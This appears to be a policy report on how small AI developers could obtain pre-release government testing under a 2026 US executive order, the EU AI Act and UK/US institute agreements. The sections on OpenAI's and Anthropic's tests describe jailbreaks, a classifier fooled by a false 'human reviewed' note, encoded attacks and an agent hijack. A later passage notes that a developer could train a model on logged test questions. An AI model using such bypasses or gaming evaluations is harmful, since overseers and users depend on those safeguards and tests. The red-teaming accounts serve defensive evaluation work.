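In June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to build a second route to government testing, separate from CAISI's agreements with large companies. The order sets no minimum size for developers, so its text does not exclude small ones. But the White House has not published the rules, and according to several news reports they exclude models with open weights. A startup that keeps a model with strong hacking abilities on its own servers might qualify, but a university lab that plans to publish its model's weights almost certainly would not.

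### What the order says

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with models before release. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the system. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

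Under section 3(a), the agencies must develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director and others, but the wording is slightly unclear on whether the director sets the threshold, designates each model, or both. The agencies are also to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

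The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but is very poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. Because the benchmark is secret, a developer cannot work out whether its own model reaches the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed the missing definition among the points Congress might examine.

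Section 3(b) tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers, who would be able to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model, with confidentiality and security protections, for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access

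The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. The rest would be organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure, which could use a powerful hacking model to find and fix their own weaknesses before the public gets the model.

Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence or clearance to develop, publish or release a model, but that limit applies only to section 3. The export controls on Anthropic's models came ten days after the order, and the company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June.

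Section 3 of the order does not define "AI developers" or mention a developer's revenue, staff or computing power. A twelve-person lab therefore has the same standing as OpenAI. Neither could use the order to make officials answer a request, because section 5 states that it creates no right enforceable against the government. The work also depends on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the technical tasks would get.

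The order could have been more burdensome. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared the two versions and found that the draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, more than twice the university lab's entire schedule. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* calls the 90-day review mandatory, but BGR, whose comparison is more detailed, describes it as voluntary, like the review in the final order.

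### A framework that only some companies have seen

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been finished on time. The official would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials previewed it at the White House the next day to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia staff also took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Forlini (2026) wrote in Fortune that only a select group of possible participants would know the details.

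Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the fullest account. The framework covers frontier models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models. The people briefed expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out.

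This definition is narrower than the order's, which does not distinguish between open and closed models. It may be broader in another respect, since "national security risks" could include biological weapons as well as hacking. But the order's benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, and no report describes a biological test under the framework.

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source companies were generally excluded from the administration's conversations about the framework. A company that missed the briefing may still be eligible, but it would have trouble deciding whether to apply. On the morning of the meeting, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* warned that companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about opting in. They would be offering their most valuable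 property without having seen the government's terms for handling it.

Even some of those who were briefed felt they had received little guidance on how the framework would work, according to Mitchell's sources. Others said this was because the framework would change as the technology developed. A large company can call an official when the rules are vague, but a small developer usually has only the published text, which in this case is just the order.

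### Are open-weight models excluded or undecided?

The news reports from the first week of August appear to conflict. One of the two Axios stories of 4 August said that open-source models had come up at the meetings, but its sources did not elaborate. The other reported that the framework excluded open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same, citing three people familiar with the policy. *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that officials had told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would not face testing. But Mitchell reported on 5 August that officials were considering whether to include open-weight models.

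Mitchell's story largely resolves the difference between "excluded" and "under consideration", because her sources addressed it directly. They said open models were exempt from the framework in August, but officials might add them later. The vague early report doesn't contradict either description.

These accounts all come from unnamed people describing the same set of meetings, some of whom may have spoken to more than one reporter. Outsiders cannot check the wording without the text. But the reports agree on the main point, and nothing published since indicates that officials have added open models. The order does not exempt them, so the administration could probably change its position by editing the framework, without issuing a new order.

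The White House did not explain the exemption. One of two reasons Tech Brew suggested was that anyone can download open weights and remove the safeguards, which would make a safety review fairly ineffective. This is a good argument against testing a model's refusals, but a weak one against the benchmark in section 3(a), which measures what a model can do.

Tech Brew's other explanation, which it thought more likely, was that the administration wanted American companies to build more open models to compete with China's. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had said publicly that he wanted to support American open-source AI. On this view, the exemption helps open developers by sparing them a review that might delay a release, although it is less useful to a developer that wants the review.

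Leaving out Chinese models also has a practical explanation. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that a voluntary arrangement with developers was "never going to be the right tool" for them (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). That doesn't explain why an American university should be unable to volunteer.

A gap in the reported wording might help such a university. According to Axios, the framework includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Outsiders cannot download any model before its release, so a lab could argue that its model still counts as closed-source during the weeks when a review would happen. Officials would probably reject this argument, because the people who described the exemption seem to have meant models that developers intend to publish, but only the framework's text could settle the question.

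### The coalition letter and the lawsuit

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts to protect confidentiality or national security, but argued that it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

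The letter's signatories argued that secrecy disadvantages smaller and open-source labs, and that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could shape the market, help those companies capture their regulator and entrench the use of their models. They did not explain how. The Next Web offered a partial explanation, writing that a review is a burden and that a company that knows the rules in advance can design its product and schedule around them.

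This argument works well for a small company with a closed model. It could design its safeguards and security and set its launch date without knowing what reviewers will want, while reviewers have already told OpenAI. The argument applies less directly to open-weight developers, who have no review to prepare for as long as the exemption lasts. Their main disadvantage is that they do not know what level of capability the government considers dangerous or whether next year's rules will cover them.

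On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four agencies, under the Freedom of Information Act, for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the legal basis. It said it was not asking for the classified benchmark. It received no records and sued the agencies on 1 September. It also said in its complaint that people who write open-source software "seemingly have no means" of becoming trusted partners and so of getting early access to other developers' models.

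The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents. The most detailed account of the refusal, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) from the small news site Bot Mutiny, reports that on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

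Another 28 records were messages to AI labs specifying which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. They date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began choosing partners before they finished the framework and continued afterwards. The government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists. An organisation that is not already a customer of a leading lab may therefore have little chance of being chosen.

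The remaining record was a draft of the executive order dated 24 May. The government cited it as the record covering the framework's legal authority and also withheld it.

### The reasons for secrecy

In August, according to Mitchell, defenders of the secrecy cited national security and noted that the framework was still evolving. In a more formal letter in October, the government claimed that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also relied on a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information and on the protection for internal deliberations and privileged communications.

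The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what a White House official said in August. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the official told reporters that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast" something to everyone. The exemption the government later cited covers classified material. Perhaps officials classified the document afterwards, or perhaps parts of it were always classified and the official was speaking imprecisely.

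There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. As The Next Web pointed out, a published framework could show adversaries what the government checks and what it misses. But the same article noted that officials could describe who conducts a review and how long it takes without revealing the tests. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, similarly told Mitchell that the benchmark might deserve classification but the programme's workings did not.

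The second position is more convincing for a small developer. To apply, the developer would need to know whom to contact, which models are eligible, how the government will protect the developer's files and whether the developer will get a report. Publishing those answers would help a foreign hacker very little. The president has already published the 30-day limit and the NSA director's role in the order, apparently without harm.

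The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the withheld records by 6 November. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes two other steps the administration has since taken. Trump signed the September accord, and on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Neither step revises the framework, but the force could recommend changes. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

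### The university lab under section 3

The following is an interpretation of the order's text. No agency has published guidance on how the order applies to a lab that releases weights directly.

The benchmark in section 3(a) could help with the cyber tests the lab wants, but not the biological ones. The lab might also benefit from the promise to share assessments with "developers and researchers", since academics are researchers. A summary of how similar models had scored would be useful even if nobody tested the lab's own. But officials decide what is "appropriate" to share, and results from a classified benchmark may not go to people without security clearances.

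The first option in section 3(b) seems to fit this situation, since the lab has a model under development and can ask whether the model is covered. The order does not name an office to receive the question. The lab could write to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which received the customer lists and led the government's reply in the lawsuit, and copy CAISI, industry's official point of contact. It should ask for a reply within a few days.

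The government would most likely turn down a twelve-person lab, either because the lab plans to publish the weights or because its model falls below the threshold. The lab would learn nothing about its model from a refusal over publishing the weights. A refusal over the threshold would be only mildly reassuring, because the threshold would be for the most advanced systems, and a model below it could still be the most capable hacking tool that anyone can download.

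If the answer were yes, the lab would run into the wording of the 30-day clause. The clock runs back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", and the order assumes a sequence in which the government gets the model first, then the partners, then presumably everyone else. A lab that posts its weights online skips the middle stage. There are at least three ways to read the clause in that case:

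- The clause doesn't apply, because there is no release to partners from which to count.
- Publication counts as the release to partners, because partners can download the model at the same moment as everyone else. The government would then get up to 30 days before publication.
- The lab can create the missing stage by giving the model to a few chosen organisations, such as hospitals, before it publishes.

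The second reading best fits the apparent purpose, since the government presumably wants to see a dangerous model before strangers do. The third is closest to the wording, but it would delay publication.

The schedule is a problem under any of them. The lab needs its report by day 28, so a review that took the maximum 30 days would finish too late even if it started on the first day. Officials might finish sooner, but the order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. Section 3(b) is about giving the government access, and it does not require the government to run any particular test or send the developer a report.

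The option to help select trusted partners would be of little use to the lab, because everyone would have the model on publication day. Section 3(c) is more useful. The lab can skip the framework or leave partway through, and the order gives nobody the power to block publication on those grounds.

The lab could improve its chances by changing its release plan. If it first offered the model through its own servers, as it might do anyway to watch how people use it, the model would be closed-source at the time of review. The lab could also give trusted partners early access, as the order envisages. It would still have to show state-of-the-art capability and give up its plan to publish in six weeks.

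A cybersecurity startup with a closed model has a much better case. Its model could score well on a cyber benchmark even if it were small and poor at everything except finding software flaws. The startup has customers who could serve as trusted partners, and it could still change the model if reviewers found a problem after launch. It should ask for a determination, and for the framework's confidentiality terms in writing before it hands over any files.

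## Does the EU AI Office test models before release?

The EU AI Office does not offer pre-release testing as a service, and the AI Act gives developers no right to request a test. The Office can evaluate a model for its own purposes, but a news search found no report that it had done so by early December 2026. A voluntary code requires a few developers to arrange outside testing themselves, but most small developers fall below its threshold.

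### When the Office may evaluate a model

Article 92 of the AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, allows the Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance if the information it has demanded from the provider is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model with systemic risk, meaning one capable enough that its provider has extra duties, to investigate risks at EU level, mainly after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

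Article 92 does not require the Office to send the provider a report. Before demanding access, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" about the provider's own tests and safeguards, but the provider cannot use the dialogue to get its model tested.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission demand a model's weights and source code, access to the servers that host it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also specify how fast the model must respond and require the provider to switch off logs that would record what the testers do. Testers who rely on a provider's voluntary cooperation would have to negotiate for all of this.

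The Office's own staff can carry out an evaluation, or the Commission can appoint outside experts. The unit responsible had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can find outside experts through an open call, a standing list, the scientific panel or ordinary procurement. To judge whether an expert is independent, it looks at the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

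Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the provider to pay a fee. The Commission presumably pays its testers, and the provider pays to give them access. For a lab with twelve staff, that could mean renting hardware to run the model at the required speed.

### Does the power reach an unreleased model?

Stan (2026) says in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not mention release, so the answer depends on other provisions, which support different answers.

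The Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to DATUREX's *Art. 2 AI Act*. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before market release, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. On this reading, the Office cannot evaluate a model that its developer has never released.

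The Commission's guidelines suggest that its oversight could begin before a model's release. Once a model qualifies as general-purpose, its provider's duties apply from the start of the main training run, according to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference site on the Act. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also allows the Commission to prevent a model from being made available on the market if the provider appears to be breaking the Act. This wording suggests that officials can act before a release, though it might only mean that they can stop further distribution of a model already on sale.

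Under the Act, a developer also puts a model on the market if it keeps the model to itself but sells a product built on it, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* points out.

The Office's legal case for evaluating an unreleased model would be strongest against a company training a very large successor to a model it already sells, and weakest against a first-time developer whose modest model is still on its own machines. This legal uncertainty matters more to developers who want to avoid an evaluation than to those who want one, because the Office would choose which models to evaluate even if its power clearly covered unreleased ones.

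### Which small developers the rules cover

The rules depend heavily on training compute, which the guidelines measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can do a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times as much.

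A common rule of thumb converts these figures into model sizes:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 7 billion parameters passes 10²³ FLOP after training on about 2.4 trillion tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. One with 70 billion parameters passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about 24 trillion tokens. A startup or a university with time on a supercomputer can reach 10²³ FLOP, but few small developers could afford 10²⁵.

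A specialised model does not count as general-purpose, even if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. The institute's overview gives models for transcription and weather forecasting as examples. A protein model probably would not count either, even if it could help someone design a toxin, and in that case the Office could not evaluate it under Article 92.

A provider can contest the presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as having it. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code on systemic risk assumed that the duties for such models would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In their statement, published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to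 update the threshold or supplement it with other measures. Otherwise, smaller developers may become subject to rules written for the largest companies.

Many small developers modify someone else's model instead of training their own. They become providers only if they change it substantially. Under the guidelines, that generally means using more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Suppose a lab downloads a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and trains it further on virology papers. The lab would become a provider if it used more than 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but it would almost certainly use a tiny fraction of that. It would have none of a provider's duties, even if the extra training made the model much more useful to someone working with dangerous viruses.

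Developers who publish their weights can get a partial exemption. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) quotes the conditions in Article 53(2). The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. A licence that forbids commercial use would probably not qualify.

The exemption removes the duty to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, a limit that the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) repeated in its documentation rules. Publishing weights therefore reduces a small developer's paperwork but does not make a test more likely.

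The Act also excludes models built solely for scientific research, and most research and testing before a model reaches the market. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act often does not account for how AI researchers work. For example, academics publish weights so that others can check and extend their results, but this also makes a working model available to every company in Europe.

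Much may depend on whether the release is commercial. Under the Act, a developer makes a model available on the market when it supplies the model in the course of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. A university could argue that an academic release is not commercial, but a startup that gives away weights to attract customers would have a much harder time arguing this.

### Outside testers under the Code of Practice

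The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires something close to pre-release testing, but the developer has to arrange it.

Signatories commit to having independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. The developer must give them enough time and suitable access, including to a version with reduced safeguards where appropriate. Under the chapter, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks.

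A signatory can skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have completed the chapter's full risk assessment. Apart from minor differences, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of the relevant danger. The signatory must also know the reference model well, and the chapter assumes this for the signatory's own earlier models. A company that releases a new model every few months can therefore use this exception quite easily, while a newcomer has no earlier model of its own to compare against.

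The other exception is for signatories that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. They can still release the model, but must account for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether its risks are acceptable. This prevents a shortage of testers from blocking a small developer's release, but the model can then reach the public without an outside test.

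Under the chapter, small and medium-sized enterprises, and slightly larger firms known as small mid-caps, "may contact the AI Office, which may provide support or resources" to help them meet the requirement for external evaluation. The second "may" leaves the Office free to refuse. The chapter does not specify whether the support would be money, computing time or an introduction to a tester, or set a deadline for a reply.

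The offer also reaches very few developers, because a company would have to be small, have signed the Code and have a model with systemic risk. A university lab or volunteer group might not count as an enterprise.

Neither the Commission's guidance page for providers nor the published accounts of its first enforcement requests mention a company that has received this support. Such support could easily stay private, so this is only weak evidence that no company has received it.

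Signatories also promise to give outside evaluators free access to their models after release, and smaller companies can ask the Office for help with that too. Publishing the weights is one permitted way to provide this access. An academic lab may therefore benefit more from the Code by testing other developers' models than by seeking a test of its own.

The Office might not see a signatory's full test results until after the model is released to the public. The developer must send the Office a safety report by the time of release, but if the Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days later. It must still promptly provide an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

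### What the Office has bought, and what it has done

In 2025 the Commission invited bids for €9.08 million of technical help with AI safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reported. Five of the six contracts cover particular risks:

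- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of human control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes

The sixth is for software and cloud support for testing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls for contractors to build evaluation tools that will be private to the Commission. The contractors must also be ready to run red-teaming (simulated attacks on a model) and uplift studies on demand. Keeping the tools private makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass the evaluations, but it also prevents small labs from using the tools to test their own models.

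A consortium led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, won the weapons contract. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes three years of work that includes assessments of frontier models. One of FAR.AI's partners, SecureBio, had already won a contract from CAISI for biological threat evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). The consultancy Technopolis is working on sociotechnical risks, according to *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (Technopolis Group, 2026).

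These contractors work for the Commission, and FAR.AI's announcement does not invite developers to submit models. A lab could try to hire a contractor privately, but the Commission would then have to consider that contract if it later wanted the same contractor to evaluate the lab's model.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

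So far the Office is known to have used only its power to request information. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of questions covered safety, security and independent external evaluations, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.

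The Office sent another set of letters to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with it. A small developer's first contact with the Office is probably more likely to be a letter about training data than a test.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more information about recent safety incidents. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow up such requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The signatories objected that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter suggests that no evaluation was public by then, although the Office could have started one confidentially.

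Even people who want the Office to do more are not asking it to test small developers' models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit in FAR.AI's consortium, wanted regulators to focus on the few providers with the most capable models, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

### Regulatory sandboxes

Small developers seem to need something like a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a company develops and tests a product under an authority's supervision before putting it on the market. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, describes sandboxes as places for AI systems, which are applications such as a chatbot or a medical tool. It treats a general-purpose model as a component of such a system.

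A startup could therefore apply with a product built on its model, and the authority might examine some of the model's behaviour while testing the product. A lab that only wants to publish weights has no obvious product to submit, and it is unclear whether any national sandbox would accept a model on its own. Member states discussed their experience with sandboxes at the AI Board's November meeting, but Uuk's summary gives no details.

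### The university lab below the presumption

Suppose the university lab's language model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens. Training took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the model probably counts as general-purpose but is far below the threshold for presuming systemic risk. If the lab releases it under a suitable open licence, it doesn't have to provide the technical documentation. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data if publication counts as placing the model on the market.

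The Office could evaluate the model only to check whether the lab meets duties like these, and only if the lab's documents were insufficient. These duties do not include finding out whether the model helps people make biological weapons, which is what the lab wants to know.

The lab can still write to the Office. The European Commission expects providers to collaborate informally with the Office's technical staff, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. If the lab reported an alarming biology score, the scientific panel might issue an alert or the Commission might consider designating the model as having systemic risk. The lab could then get an evaluation, but designation would bring duties that twelve people could hardly meet in six weeks.

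### The university lab above the presumption

Suppose the lab uses a national supercomputer to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens. The training takes about 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. The lab must notify the Commission and loses the open-source exemption. It must also evaluate the model and reduce any systemic risks, unless it can argue that its release is purely academic and falls outside the Act.

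If the lab signs the Code, it must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before release and look for an outside evaluator. A public call and a test of 20 business days each would take eight weeks in total, two more than the lab has, and leave no time to fix anything the test finds. The lab should therefore start looking for an evaluator before it finishes training the model. If it might count as a small enterprise, it should ask the Office for help at the same time.

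The Office could also evaluate the model itself, since it may investigate systemic risks without first finding fault with the lab's documents. But it has no duty to begin an evaluation, let alone finish one before the planned release, and once the weights are published, an order to withdraw the model could not get them back.

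## What must a developer hand over and agree to?

Anthropic and OpenAI have given government testers versions of their models without safeguards, internal documents and regular access to their engineers. Neither testing institute appears to have published a full agreement, so the known terms come from company posts and short official statements. None of these sets a fee, a liability clause or a minimum security standard for the developer. The main demand on a small lab would probably be staff time, and the lab would have to raise the legal questions itself.

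### What the published texts promise

The nearest thing to a published agreement is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which also covers public services and science. In it, Google DeepMind promises the UK institute "priority technical access to its frontier models" and a fuller exchange of technical information. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, runs for 36 months and creates no financial commitments. Signing it is not supposed to affect the company's bids for government contracts. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (February 2025) is also voluntary and non-binding.

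The Google DeepMind text does not define "priority" or set a date by which access must begin. It has no clause on who owns test results, who may publish them or how the institute must protect a model. Its data rules deal only with privacy law.

Those details may be in unpublished documents. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, wrote that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute on testing since November 2023, two years before the memorandum. They announced a second memorandum, for research, under which the company shares proprietary models, data and ideas and the two sides publish joint reports. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* presents this research as building on the existing testing work. So neither memorandum seems to contain the working rules for a test.

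The texts of the US agreements are not public either. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* summarised the 2024 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which set out how the institute would get access to each company's "major new models" before and after release. The institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. CAISI has since renegotiated the terms, and NIST described the new agreements in a few sentences.

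The closest example for a smaller developer is the UK government's June 2025 *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities*. It says that joint work on AI security "may include exploring research collaborations" with the institute, on subjects such as societal resilience and the risks of new capabilities. This research provision is much looser than Google DeepMind's promise of access.

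### OpenAI's tests in 2025

The most detailed public account of a test is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). In May 2025 the UK institute began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI was building against biological misuse. The work continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, in July, and of GPT-5 in August. The testers therefore had roughly three months before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI gave them:

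- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails removed
- its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse
- tests with selected protections switched off, including the system that bans accounts

The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, single attacks that get a model to answer many different forbidden questions. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations for the testers as results came in. OpenAI did not say how many people took part, but it described the British team as a mix of specialists in biosecurity and attacking AI systems, and said its own technical staff worked with them directly.

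The institute produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, others to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden content. The testers also found settings that let malicious content in or out of the product without triggering moderation, which OpenAI corrected. The company did not say whether it had dealt with every report before launch.

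The institute judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Someone could still develop a universal jailbreak, but this took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. An ordinary user would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

CAISI tested the computer security of ChatGPT Agent that July. Its staff used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the product after its release. They found two flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which uses planted instructions to take control of an AI agent. The combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within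 one business day.

### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both institutes' tests of models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The tests focused on Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks. Anthropic supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so that testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. It also gave them the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses, lists of specific prohibited requests and the classifiers' score for each attempt. The two sides were in daily contact during critical phases.

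One early classifier let harmful content through if the attacker added a note falsely claiming that a human had reviewed it, which Anthropic patched. Another attack encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers did not recognise them, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards against the whole class of attack. The company did not give dates for individual tests or say how long they took.

The companies wrote both accounts, though NIST and the AI Security Institute referred readers to them. Both describe unusually close work. OpenAI counted its collaborations among the deepest of their kind, and a first test of a small lab's model would probably involve much less collaboration.

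### Documented and undocumented terms

The right-hand column of this table lists points on which outsiders can only guess.

| Term | Documented | Inferred or unpublished |
|---|---|---|
| Form of access | Anthropic and OpenAI supplied reduced-safeguard versions | Testers probably used the companies' servers, since OpenAI had to switch off account bans |
| Confidentiality | The AI Security Institute described code names for companies and tests, and need-to-know access | The wording of any non-disclosure agreement |
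| Intellectual property | Isaac and Larter described sharing proprietary models for research | Who owns test results, tools and modified models |
| Classified settings | NIST said its agreements support them | Where the model runs and what the developer may learn |
| Feedback | Both companies received findings they could act on | Any deadline or minimum content for a report |
| Publication | Both companies and both institutes have published accounts | Who must approve publication |
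| Leaving | The Google DeepMind memorandum is voluntary | What happens to copies the institute holds |

Anthropic and OpenAI did not list source code or training data among what they gave government testers in 2025. OpenAI later agreed to give some of both to four private evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A small developer might therefore be able to get a government test without handing over its training data, which is often what it has the least right to share.

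### What a lab of twelve would have to do

No source gives the price of taking part or the number of hours it requires. The following estimates apply the documented terms to the university lab with six weeks until release.

Legal review could easily be the first delay. A university's lawyers would probably want to read even a non-binding memorandum, and any confidentiality agreement that came with it would presumably be binding. If the lab built its model on another developer's, someone must check that the licence allows the lab to give a copy to a government. Academics should also ask early whether they may describe the test in their own paper. The lab does not need to accept joint research as well. Microsoft agreed to develop shared datasets and workflows with CAISI, but it has more staff to spare.

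The version with reduced safeguards may be the easiest thing to hand over, because a lab that trained its model to refuse dangerous requests has probably kept a copy from just before that training. Testers are likely to want more. In 2024 the AI Security Institute asked for the ability to fine-tune a model, the developer's own test results, and regular discussions with the people who had the most experience of evaluating the model. In a group of twelve, only two people may have that experience, and they may also be busy finishing the model.

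The institute also wanted guarantees that developers would not log its tests. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model to give reassuring answers. If the test ran on the developer's own server, an engineer would have to turn off the logs and satisfy the institute that they were off. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods could eventually reduce some of this work for both sides.

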